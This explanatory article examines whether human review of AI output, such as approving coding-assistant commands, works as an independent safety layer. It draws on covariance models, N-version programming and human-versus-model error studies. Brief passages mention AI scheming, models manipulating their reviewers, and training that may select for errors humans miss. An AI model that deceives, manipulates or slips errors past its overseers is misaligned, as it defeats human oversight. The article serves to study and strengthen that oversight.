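# Correlated errors between humans and AI assistants, and whether human review counts as an independent safety layer

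## What would make a human check an independent safety layer?

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system produces before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist reads a scan alongside detection software, or a programmer approves the commands that a coding assistant proposes to run. Safety arguments often treat the reviewer as a separate layer of protection and multiply the AI's error rate by the rate at which the reviewer misses errors, which gives a small combined failure rate. This calculation is valid only if the AI and the reviewer fail independently, and there are several reasons to expect that they do not.

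Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it acts. Suppose, for illustration, that one proposed command in a thousand is dangerous and that the user approves one dangerous command in ten. Then one command in ten thousand does harm (0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001). The user's review makes harm ten times less likely than it would be with no review, and adding a second, equally good reviewer would seem to make it a hundred times less likely.

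Assuming that a reviewer misses only one dangerous action in ten is generous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This is weak evidence of poor review, since most requests are harmless. But in a test Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks, and a plainly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request partway through each session. The testers stopped it 143 times, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automated check. Real users may do better, since the testers had no code of their own at stake. With the testers' miss rate, the multiplication removes about a seventh of the danger, compared with nine tenths under the original guess.

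A better reviewer would fix that problem, but the dangerous command would still be one that the experimenters planted. A person who catches a planted command may not catch the ones that Claude itself would propose. Those might look more plausible, come with a convincing explanation, or depend on some detail of the system that neither Claude nor the user understands.

### Layers, holes and independence

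Long before AI, engineers used several layers of protection so that one could fail without disaster, an approach they call defense in depth. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Defense in depth* describes the version used for nuclear plants, in which layers should be independent and redundant so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon." Redundancy, as NRC (2016) explains in a blog post, means that more than one component performs the same function, such as several pumps. The post lists independence as a separate principle. Two pumps powered by the same cable are redundant but not independent, because cutting the cable stops both.

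The best-known picture of this idea is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each protection is a slice of cheese, its weaknesses are the holes, and an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, an article on the metaphor's use in medicine, adds that the holes open and close at random, and harm follows when they align by chance. Extra slices are so valuable because the holes align only by chance. If something causes the holes to open in the same place at the same time, the same number of slices gives much less protection.

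The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) says AI developers are adopting defense in depth to limit the damage when an individual safeguard fails. Help Net Security's article on the report's findings, *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, reproduces a Swiss cheese diagram. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) find that documents from Google DeepMind and OpenAI also appeal to defense in depth.

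A reviewer's miss rate is the share of errors put before them that they fail to catch. An escape is an AI error that the reviewer misses. A joint failure is a case where two checks both fail, so every escape is a joint failure of the AI and its reviewer. Two checks fail independently if learning that one has failed doesn't change the probability that the other has. The probability of a joint failure is the product of the two separate failure probabilities if and only if the checks fail independently.

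Dung and Mai illustrate how much independence matters with an example of ten safety techniques, each of which fails 10% of the time, where disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of disaster is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, the probability is one in ten, and nine of the techniques add nothing. A single technique that failed 1% of the time would then be ten times safer than all ten together. Dung and Mai are discussing methods for training and controlling AI, but the same arithmetic applies when one of the layers is a person.

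Multiplying an AI's error rate by a reviewer's miss rate gives the rate of undetected errors if the miss rate was measured on that AI's own errors under the conditions of real use. Usually it was measured on something else, such as planted errors or the reviewer's work before the AI arrived. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on software that AI models write, defend and test, Ghanem (2026) proposes a criterion for correlation: a checker is correlated with a builder if it overlooks that builder's flaws more often than flaws from other sources. By this criterion, the same checker may be independent of one builder and correlated with another, so certifying a reviewer as "independent" makes sense only if the certification specifies the builder.

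People often confuse independence with conditional independence, a weaker condition in which two checks do not influence each other on a given case but may both find the same cases hard. Suppose that half of an AI's cases are easy and half are hard. The AI errs on 2% of the easy cases and 18% of the hard ones, an average of 10%. Its reviewer misses 10% of errors on easy cases and 50% on hard ones, an average of 30% if errors are planted evenly across the two. Multiplying the averages predicts undetected errors in 3% of cases. Calculating the two halves separately gives 0.2% for the easy cases and 9% for the hard ones, or 4.6% overall. The true rate is higher because the AI errs most on the cases where the reviewer misses most, even though neither influences the other. Ghanem expresses the gap between the two answers as a covariance and finds that software verification standards implicitly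 assume full independence.

### The multiplication in current use

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) multiplies human and AI miss rates as if their errors were independent. The paper replies to a laboratory safety benchmark whose creators judged current AI models unsafe for laboratory work because the models failed to exceed 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that a model need not be accurate on its own to be useful as a second pair of eyes. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 40%, multiplying the two rates gives 8% that both miss. With a 70% accurate AI, the figure is 6%. For a tired researcher on a night shift who notices only half the hazards, adding the 70% accurate AI reduces the share missed from 50% to 15%.

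In Radpour's arrangement the AI audits the person, the reverse of the coding case. If their errors are independent, the share of hazards both miss is the product of their miss rates, 8%, regardless of who checks first. If independence isn't assumed, the same miss rates allow any share from zero, if the AI catches every hazard the researcher overlooks, to 20%, if it catches none of them.

Radpour acknowledges that the benefit depends on human and AI errors being weakly correlated, and identifies uncritical deference to incorrect AI output as the most dangerous regime. The paper then asserts that the errors of an AI in an advisory or auditing role "remain largely uncorrelated with human attentional failures", because a language model does not get tired or develop tunnel vision. That is a fair reason to expect some difference between their errors, but it does not establish independence, since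 a model that never tires can still miss the same hazard as a tired person if the hazard is obscure enough. Radpour also cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is better evidence that the AI helped than that its errors were independent, because AI support can reduce errors whenever the AI's errors only partly overlap with the human's.

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) make a similar calculation for computer security in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*. They simulate three detectors that miss roughly 38%, 28% and 45% of attacks. Multiplied together, these rates leave about 5% of attacks undetected, and AI assistance at each layer reduces that to 1.6%. A human analyst with a fixed accuracy of 90% then reviews the alerts. When the analyst reviews all of them, detection falls from 98.4% to 88.5%, because the analyst sees only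 what the detectors have flagged and so can dismiss a genuine alert but can't find an attack that all three missed. The review cuts false alarms from 14.3% to 0.7%, but even an analyst whose errors were independent of the detectors' would add no protection against the attacks they missed. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that real attacks often get past correlated layers together, and that they hold the analyst's accuracy constant when fatigue might well lower it.

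### Five routes to correlation

Human and AI failures can become correlated in at least five ways.

1. Shared difficulty arises when the same cases are hard for the AI and for the reviewer, as in the example of the easy and hard halves.
2. Influence arises when the reviewer has seen the AI's answer: in a mathematical model of safety engineering, *The Competence Shadow* (2026) has reviewers who start from the AI's list of hazards keep only 16.8% of their independent ability to identify others, before any allowance for time pressure.
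3. Shared input misleads both parties through one faulty or selective source, and in the simulations of *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) a faulty observation common to three AI reviewers raised the failure rate of their two-out-of-three vote from 0.4% to 99.6%.
4. Training can select for errors that people miss, because reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer, relies on what Dung and Mai call a strong assumption, that raters recognize good performance.
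5. Long-run convergence occurs as people and AI systems adapt to each other under organizational pressure, until review becomes, in the words of *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), "confirmation rather than scrutiny".

The 16.8% follows from parameters that the modelers chose as representative, and the 99.6% describes simulated reviewers, so neither number was measured in people. They show how large the effects could be if the models are right.

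Ghanem expects a person and a model to share fewer blind spots than two models do, because different processes shaped them, on different data and toward different objectives. Some evidence supports this. Images subtly altered to fool AI classifiers sway human observers only under severe time limits, and even then far less than they sway other models. But Ghanem thinks the independence of a particular person from a particular machine should be measured, and that a badly organized review easily destroys it. For example, a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view has already lost some independence.

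### Weak reviewers and correlated reviewers

Human review can fail even when its errors aren't correlated with the AI's, because a reviewer can be independent and still bad. Someone who approves or rejects each AI output by tossing a coin misses half of all errors, regardless of what the AI got wrong. Multiplying the AI's error rate by the reviewer's miss rate then gives exactly the rate of errors that get through. The coin halves that rate, but it also rejects half of the good work. By contrast, a specialist might catch 95% of planted errors but have learned the subject from the same textbooks as the AI and share its one serious misconception. If the AI's remaining errors all stem from that misconception, the specialist will catch almost none of them, so the 95% doesn't predict how well the specialist will check the AI's work.

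Something like the specialist's predicament appears in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on safety-relevant tasks in six domains. With the forms of AI assistance it tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. Both can happen at once because overall accuracy also counts the cases that the AI got right, where agreeing with it is correct. The people whose accuracy rose were still a worse second layer, since a second layer helps only on the cases that the first gets wrong.

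The two faults also occur together in practice. Google DeepMind has written a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that a model is incapable of *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects to the case's "unjustified reliance on human oversight". The reviewers complain that the case does not specify what the oversight consists of in operational terms, and they name automation bias, alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by the model's outputs as predictable ways for it to fail. Fatigue and time pressure can make a person miss any kind of error, whoever made it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output or its silence instead of looking for evidence oneself, links the person's misses to the machine's mistakes, and so does manipulation.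 More time and fewer alerts might fix the fatigue and time pressure but leave automation bias and manipulation nearly unchanged.

Anthropic's test can be used to roughly separate weakness from correlation, because Anthropic also ran an automated check on the same 1,053 dangerous commands. This compares the human testers with a second checker, not with the AI that proposes the commands. The testers let through 86.4% of the commands and the automated check let through 11.0%, so if their errors were independent, both would let through 9.5%. Anthropic's counts imply that both let through 110 commands, or 10.4%. The errors were somewhat correlated, since the testers stopped 15% of the commands that the automated check caught but only 5% of those it let through. This correlation made little difference because the testers stopped so few commands overall. Even if they had missed every command that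 the automated check missed, the joint miss rate would have risen only to 11.0%. Correlation would matter more for a reviewer who missed only 5% of dangerous commands. The joint miss rate would then be 0.55% if the errors were independent and 5% if the automated check also missed everything the reviewer missed, a ninefold difference that can't be detected from the individual miss rates.

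## How much is a second check worth when failures are correlated?

In the 1980s, software engineers worked out how much protection is lost when the same cases are hard for both of two checks. They hoped to make critical programs safer through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of a program from one specification and the versions run side by side. If two versions each failed once in a thousand uses, and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million.

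### The covariance formula

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models what happens when some inputs are harder than others for every version of a program. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to versions developed by different methods, so that an input can be hard for one version and easy for another. Ghanem applies the extended model to a builder and a checker, and it fits human review equally well.

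Write a(x) for the probability that the AI errs on case x, and m(x) for the probability that the reviewer misses an error on case x if there is one. If the two are conditionally independent, the probability of an escape on case x is a(x) × m(x). The escape rate over all cases is the average of this product, E[a × m], where each case counts as often as it comes up. By definition, the covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

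escape rate = E[a] × E[m] + Cov(a, m).

A safety argument that multiplies the two average rates computes E[a] × E[m] and leaves out the covariance.

Eckhardt and Lee considered two versions drawn from the same pool of possible programs. Both versions then have the same difficulty function, so the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. Unless every input is equally hard, the programs will fail together more often than multiplying their failure probabilities predicts, even if the teams never communicate. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain why in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). Someone who sees one version fail on an unknown input has reason to think the input is hard, and therefore to expect the other version to fail too.

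A toy example has five possible inputs and four possible programs. One input makes up 99% of demands, and every program handles it correctly. A program picked at random fails on 0.58% of demands, so multiplying the failure rates of two such programs gives a predicted joint failure rate of 0.0034%. The true rate is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. The gap is this wide because all the failures fall within the other 1% of demands. If two checks fail only within the same 1% of cases, and each has a constant failure rate across those cases, their joint failure rate is a hundred times the prediction, whatever the two rates are. A good AI and a good reviewer may well be in this position, since both will have few failures outside the hardest cases.

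### When the covariance is negative, and how bad it can get

The covariance is positive when a and m both rise with a shared difficulty, such as a blurred image or an ambiguous instruction. It is zero if either rate is the same on every case, as with the reviewer who tosses a coin. It is negative if the AI tends to err where the reviewer is strong. Littlewood and Miller showed that using deliberately different methods lowers the chance of joint failure, and *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) extended the result beyond software. In theory, two sufficiently different checks can do better than independent ones. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. The one negative value they report comes from a planted-error experiment that they describe as rather contrived.

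The harm from a positive correlation is also limited. An error escapes only if the AI makes it and the reviewer misses it, so the escape rate can't exceed the AI's error rate or the reviewer's miss rate, whichever is smaller. If the AI's error rate is the smaller one, the reviewer catches nothing in the worst case. These limits mean that the escape rate can be at most the independent prediction divided by the larger of the two rates. A safety argument therefore depends more on independence when both checks are good. If the larger rate is 50%, the escape rate can be at most twice the prediction, but if both rates are 1%, it can be a hundred times the prediction.

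This guarantee requires that the reviewer can only block the AI's output and that m(x) stays fixed. A reviewer who edits the output can introduce new errors. If seeing the output worsens the reviewer's judgment, they may also do worse than a reviewer who works alone.

### A worked example

Suppose that 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard, and that the reviewer pays no attention to what the AI concluded.

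| Cases | Share | AI errs | Reviewer misses an error | Errors escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 2.9% | 9.5% | 1.05% |

Multiplying the averages, 2.9% × 9.5%, gives an expected escape rate of 0.28%. The true rate is 1.05%, 3.8 times as high, and hard cases account for 96% of the escapes. The reviewer is still useful, removing 64% of the AI's errors, but a safety argument based on multiplying the averages would have put that figure at 90.5%.

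Adding reviewers helps less than one would expect. A second reviewer with the same strengths and weaknesses, working separately from the first, lowers the escape rate from 1.05% to 0.50%. Multiplying the rates as if failures were independent would give 0.026%. Nearly all the errors the first reviewer misses are on hard cases, where the second reviewer also misses half. Each further reviewer of this kind halves the escape rate, even though each would catch nine errors in ten in a test with errors spread evenly over all the cases.

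A reviewer with different weaknesses might help more. Suppose one misses 50% of errors on the easy cases and 5% on the hard ones, perhaps a specialist who is bored by routine work. This reviewer misses 45.5% of evenly spread errors and would look far worse in a test than the reviewer who misses 9.5%, but only 0.55% of cases end in an escape, about half as many. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software, where two methods that are both inferior on average can form a better pair than the two best methods if their weaknesses differ enough. They add that difference alone isn't sufficient, because a very different method may be so unreliable that the pair is worse.

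### The coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem calls the factor of 3.8 in this example the coincident-failure ratio, which is the observed escape rate divided by the rate that independence predicts. The ratio is 1 when failures are independent and above 1 when they are correlated. It also equals the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors divided by the miss rate on errors from elsewhere. In the example, 69% of the AI's errors are on hard cases, so the reviewer misses 36% of the AI's errors, compared with 9.5% of errors spread evenly. Dividing 36 by 9.5 gives 3.8.

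This second form suggests how to measure the ratio. Ghanem proposes giving the checker a mixture of the builder's own flawed work, independently planted flaws and matching items with no flaw. The ratio should be calculated separately for each type of flaw, since a checker may be independent of a builder on memory errors but correlated with it on access rules. It should also be recalculated after every change of model. Ghanem offers the ratio as a tool and reports no measurements of it.

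The ratio depends on which cases the experimenters plant errors in. If they plant them only in easy cases, the reviewer in the example misses 5% of them and the ratio becomes 7.2, although the reviewer and the number of escapes haven't changed. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the planted errors were chosen. The miss rate on the AI's own errors is more useful for estimating risk because it doesn't depend on planted errors.

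Directly measuring how often a pair of checks fails takes many trials when failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a thousand requires about 4,600 trials without a failure, and that one in ten thousand requires about 46,000. If two checks each fail once in a thousand trials, multiplying their rates gives one in a million, which would take about 4.6 million trials to confirm by the same rule. Multiplying avoids these trials only by assuming that the checks fail independently, which the trials would test.

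### When the machine's failure changes the reader's

The covariance formula assumes that the AI's output has no effect on the reviewer. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) dropped that assumption in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. They modelled breast-cancer screening in which a reader examines X-rays with the help of software that marks suspicious features, then decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. They considered only patients who have cancer, so the software fails when it marks none of the relevant features, and the reader fails by not recalling the patient.

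They began with a model in which the software and the reader search the image separately and the covariance formula applies to the search. They found it too restrictive. Readers may treat a feature that the software marked differently from one they noticed themselves, and they may not find features and judge them in two distinct steps. Their second model, which they call sequential, simply allows the reader's failure rate to differ according to whether the software failed:

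P(reader fails) = P(reader fails | software succeeds) × P(software succeeds) + P(reader fails | software fails) × P(software fails).

They apply it separately to easy and difficult cases, with numbers that they chose for illustration but consider realistic in size.

| Cases | Share in practice | Software fails | Reader fails if software succeeds | Reader fails if software fails | Reader fails overall |
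|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% | 14.3% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% | 60.5% |
| All | 100% | 10.4% | | | 18.9% |

The same software and readers would fail on 23.5% of cancers in a trial where 20% of the cases were difficult. So a trial's failure rate doesn't apply to practice without adjusting for the mix of cases, even if everyone behaves the same way in both.

Strigini and colleagues call the reader's failure rate when the software fails, minus the rate when it succeeds, the coherence index. It is 0.04 for easy cases and 0.50 for difficult ones. The index would be 0 if the reader did equally well either way, and 1 if the reader were right exactly when the software was. For each type of case, the reader's overall failure rate equals the rate when the software succeeds plus the index times the software's failure rate.

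The index explains why making the software much more accurate may barely reduce the number of missed cancers. Suppose engineers cut its failure rate on easy cases from 7% to 0.7%. Its overall failure rate would fall by more than half, from 10.4% to 4.7%. But the share of cancers that go without a recall would fall only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers do almost as well on easy cases when the software fails as when it succeeds. A tenfold improvement on difficult cases would lower the software's overall failure rate less, to 6.7%, but would reduce missed cancers more, to 17.1%. Developers who judged the software by its own accuracy would therefore choose the improvement that prevents fewer missed cancers.

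Better software alone can only reduce the overall failure rate to 16.6%, because readers would still fail on 14% of easy cases and 40% of difficult ones even if the software never failed. Going below that requires better readers or a different way of working. The calculation also assumes that readers don't change as the software improves. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers might become less attentive, although cancers are so rare in screening that readers may not notice the improvement.

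A high index can arise even if the software doesn't mislead readers, because some images may be hard for both. Suppose the software always fails on 41% of the difficult images and never fails on the other 59%. Without the software, 90% of readers would fail on the first group, because those images are so unclear, and 40% would fail on the second. These numbers exactly reproduce the difficult row of the table, even though the software has influenced nobody. Strigini and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and note that resolving it may take more data than a trial can provide. The distinction matters in practice because hiding the software's marks until the reader has decided would reduce the software's influence but not the shared difficulty.

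### Twenty-seven programs, then forty-eight

The best-known evidence of correlated errors between people who had no influence on each other comes from programming. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to separately write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program.

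Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 that independence would predict, and eight failed together on two tests. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so the shared failures were not confined to students who had the same teachers.

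Some of the shared faults came from subtle mistakes in mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent on paper but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation, that compilers and testing remove the idiosyncratic mistakes and leave the ones that many people make. If so, correlation grows as work passes through successive checks, as it does with the second reviewer in the worked example.

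Knight and Leveson's experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and they did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. According to Littlewood and colleagues, majority votes among three of the programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 initial tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

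That ratio of 3.7 is lower than the students' ratio of ten, but it doesn't show that AI programmers are more independent, because one very poor program raised the number of coincidences expected by chance. It failed 10,469 times, and its chance overlaps with the others account for roughly three quarters of the 115 expected coincidences. Among programs in a single language, joint failures were between 17.5 and 155 times as frequent as expected. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. The specification asked about the smallest circle that contains three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle. Changing the tool or the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

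Voting nevertheless helped. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from each of the 17,296 possible trios of programs. A single program failed an average of 387 times per million tests, while a trio failed 131 times. Had the programs failed independently, the average trio would have failed about 0.3 times. Voting therefore delivered about two thirds of the improvement that independence would have allowed, which matters when deciding whether to add a check. But a safety estimate that assumed independence would have understated the trios' average failure rate by a factor of over 400.

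The average reduction of two thirds is also a poor guide to how much voting helps a particular trio. The published counts are what one would expect if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. A trio with at most one of those programs would then almost never fail, while a trio with two or three of them (31% of all trios) would fail on all 419 tests, as if there had been no vote. In fact, 68% of the trios had no failures, and the worst had exactly 419. Depending on the trio, the vote removed either nearly all of the risk from that shared mistake or none of it. Review by a particular person may likewise remove nearly all of the risk from a particular AI's mistake, or none of it.

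A larger study with simpler programs found a smaller benefit. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. Voting among five solutions raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if failures were independent. When all the solutions came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt. The calculation treats all the tests of a problem as equally hard, so some of the shortfall reflects hard tests rather than mistakes peculiar to these models, though hard tests still reduce the value of a vote.

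### Conditional independence in recent theory

Theories of how people and AI work together still often start by assuming independence. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) include conditional independence among their baseline assumptions, though they acknowledge that it may not hold in many real deployments. They assume that the person's judgment and the AI's are independent once it is known whether the patient has the disease. This is a stronger assumption than Eckhardt and Lee's, in which two checks are independent once the exact case is known. But among patients with the disease, one may have an obvious tumour and another a barely visible one, and a clinician and an AI are both more likely to miss the second. Campagner and colleagues' main theorem, on when a person and an AI together outperform either alone, does not need the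 conditional independence assumption.

They also publish counts from seven clinical studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, so the AI could not have influenced it. The ratio of actual joint errors to the number that independence predicts ranges from 1.0 to 2.4. Five of the studies used a simulated AI, whose errors depend on how the experimenters designed it. Of the two with real systems, a study of spinal X-rays gives a ratio of 1.0, but it used only twelve images. In the other, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of bowel lesions. They were wrong 23% of the time overall and 48% of the time when the AI was also wrong. Their 10,580 diagnoses included 1,371 joint errors, compared with the 663 that independence predicts. These counts combine patients with and without the condition, so part of the excess could arise because one group is harder to diagnose.

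## Do people and language models make the same mistakes separately?

Language models might share more mistakes with people than the image-analysing AI in the endoscopy study, because they learn from text that people wrote. If many writers repeat a misconception, a model trained to predict their text may repeat it too. Some questions are also hard for both people and models, because they take many steps or leave out information needed to answer them.

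There are also reasons to expect people and models to make different mistakes. People get tired, skim, and forget what they read an hour ago. But they also have senses, practical experience, such as a doctor's with patients, and often some unwritten knowledge of the situation. A model learns from far more text than anyone could read. To find out how far the mistakes overlap, researchers give people and models the same questions, without showing either side the other's answers, and compare their errors.

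### The same wrong answer

A reviewer who works out an answer first and then compares it with the AI's can catch some cases where both are wrong, because a disagreement is a reason to look again. The comparison gives no warning when the two wrong answers match, as they always do on a yes-or-no question.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) tested ten open models on 3,202 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options and answered by at least 50 students. When a model erred, it picked the students' most common wrong option between 49% and 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking a wrong option at random. The students' own errors were spread over all three wrong options, so a typical student who erred would also pick the most common one well under 100% of the time.

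The overlap depended on how Liu and colleagues posed the question. The figures above come from a format in which the model saw all four options and chose a letter. When it scored the text of each option without seeing the others, it picked the students' most common wrong answer only 39% to 44% of the time. Larger models made fewer errors, but those errors were at least as similar to the students'. In the first format, the smallest Qwen model made 1,781 errors and the largest made 435, while the share matching the students' most common wrong answer rose from 52% to 59%.

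Test writers choose wrong multiple-choice options that will tempt students, which may make matching errors more likely on tests than in ordinary work. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, also found shared errors in everyday situations. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios to complete with one of two options. In one scenario, some coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. About 79% of people correctly chose colder, but fewer than 1% did when the scenario was about stew.

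The models were sensitive to similar details. Studdiford and Lupyan sorted their main scenarios into 22 groups by topic and format. The groups that were hard for people were mostly also hard for Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google (a correlation of 0.89). People tended to repeat their errors when they saw a scenario again, so the errors were not just lapses of attention. Some may be reasonable guesses. For example, a reader who learns that Ali turned on the stove may assume that Ali is heating the stew. But a reviewer who makes the same guess as the AI will still approve its answer.

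These results resemble a classic bias in human reasoning, in which people apply the same logical rule more reliably to some subjects than to others. Earlier studies found this bias in language models too. To look for the cause, Studdiford and Lupyan switched off components inside the models that respond to the particular content of a scenario, such as stew or coffee, and the models' answers became much less like people's. Switching off components that respond to abstract relations, such as "north of", had less effect. They infer that people and models both rely heavily on matching familiar patterns, though they could run this experiment only on the models.

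### The same hard questions

Researchers often measure how far two parties err on the same questions with a statistic called error consistency, or Cohen's kappa (κ). They count the share of questions on which both parties are right or both are wrong, and compare it with the share that their accuracies would produce if they erred independently:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

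A κ of 1 means people and language models get exactly the same questions wrong, and a κ of 0 means their errors overlap only as often as they would if they were independent.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) applies this measure to 500 questions on 800 PDF documents. People and Google's Gemini 3 Pro used the same search tool, and each answered about 82% correctly. Their κ was only 0.24, which the paper takes as evidence that they "succeed on largely different questions". But its counts imply that both were right on about 360 of the 500. Only the people were right on 54, only Gemini was right on 53, and both were wrong on about 33. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 15, so the coincident-failure ratio is 2.2. The people were right on 83% of all questions but on only 62% of those that Gemini got wrong.

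A low κ is therefore compatible with a high ratio. If both parties have the same error rate e, the definition of κ implies that

P(person errs | AI errs) = e + κ(1 − e).

With an error rate of 17.5% and a κ of 0.24, this gives 37%, close to the 38% in the document study. If both error rates fell to 1% while κ stayed at 0.24, the person would still err on about 25% of the questions the AI got wrong, 25 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. κ might change as errors become rarer, but a value near 0.2 does not justify multiplying the error rates.

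In the document study, many of the errors people made differed in kind from Gemini's. People who answered incorrectly had usually found the right page but misread it. One participant listed the trousers a company allowed when asked which it didn't, and another gave the second-largest penalty in a legal case when asked for the largest. When Gemini made mistakes, it failed to find the right document as often as it misunderstood the right page. When people received the right pages from the start, they answered 99.4% of questions correctly. A reviewer who gets the relevant page along with the AI's answer might therefore catch many errors that this comparison counts as shared.

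Studies of vision also find partial overlap. In the tests of *LAION-C* (2025), κ between people and image-recognition models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, and *HumanVQA* (2026) reports modest agreement between people and 20 models that answer questions about images. But people don't agree perfectly with each other. To allow for this, Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 models with ten people who had identified objects from their silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of these were as consistent with people as people were with one another. For the other 30, median consistency was 78% of the human level. On this task, replacing a second person with a typical accurate model would make the errors somewhat more independent, but far from fully independent.

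### Physicians and language models

The best-known evidence that people and language models make different errors comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 40,762 diagnoses that physicians made of 2,133 written cases. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. Combining one physician's list with one model's list gave better results than either alone, even though most of the models outperformed the average physician.

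This worked because physicians often listed the correct diagnosis when a model had left it out. They did so in 30% to 38% of such cases, depending on the model. But physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so the cases that the models missed were also harder than average for physicians. The published percentages imply these miss rates for the models with the most and the fewest misses:

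| Physicians | Miss rate on all cases | On cases the weakest model missed | On cases the strongest model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 49% | 62% | 70% |
| Group of five | 22% | 35% | 45% |

For the strongest model, the coincident-failure ratio is 1.4 with one physician and 2.0 with a group of five. The group is the better check, since it catches 55% of the cases the model misses, while a single physician catches 30%. But assuming independence would overstate the group's protection more than the single physician's. Under that assumption, the group would be expected to miss 22% of those cases, but it actually misses 45%.

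Zöller and colleagues found that when a physician and a model were both wrong, they often put different diagnoses first, and they agreed less often than they did overall. This is partly because a case has few correct diagnoses and thousands of wrong ones, but comparing separate answers would still expose some of the joint failures. Two models agreed with each other more often than a model and a physician did, especially when both were wrong.

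The cases came from a teaching platform, whose editors may have preferred interesting cases to the routine ones doctors mostly see. Zöller and colleagues therefore think that combining physicians and models would help less in practice.

### Lay people on nine hundred questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, come closer to the oversight of AI systems. Some of their questions test reading, reasoning or knowledge. Others present a transcript of an AI assistant at work and ask whether its behaviour is suspicious. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and Xu and colleagues took its most common answer. They recruited 420 lay people online, collected three to five answers to each question, and took the majority answer. On the same 952 questions, the results were:

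| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 390 (41.0%) | 266 (27.9%) |
| AI wrong | 85 (8.9%) | 211 (22.2%) |

The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions and the human majority on 49.9%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 31.1% × 50.1% = 15.6% of the questions. Both were wrong on 22.2%, which is 1.42 times as many. The human majority was right on only 29% of the questions that the AI got wrong.

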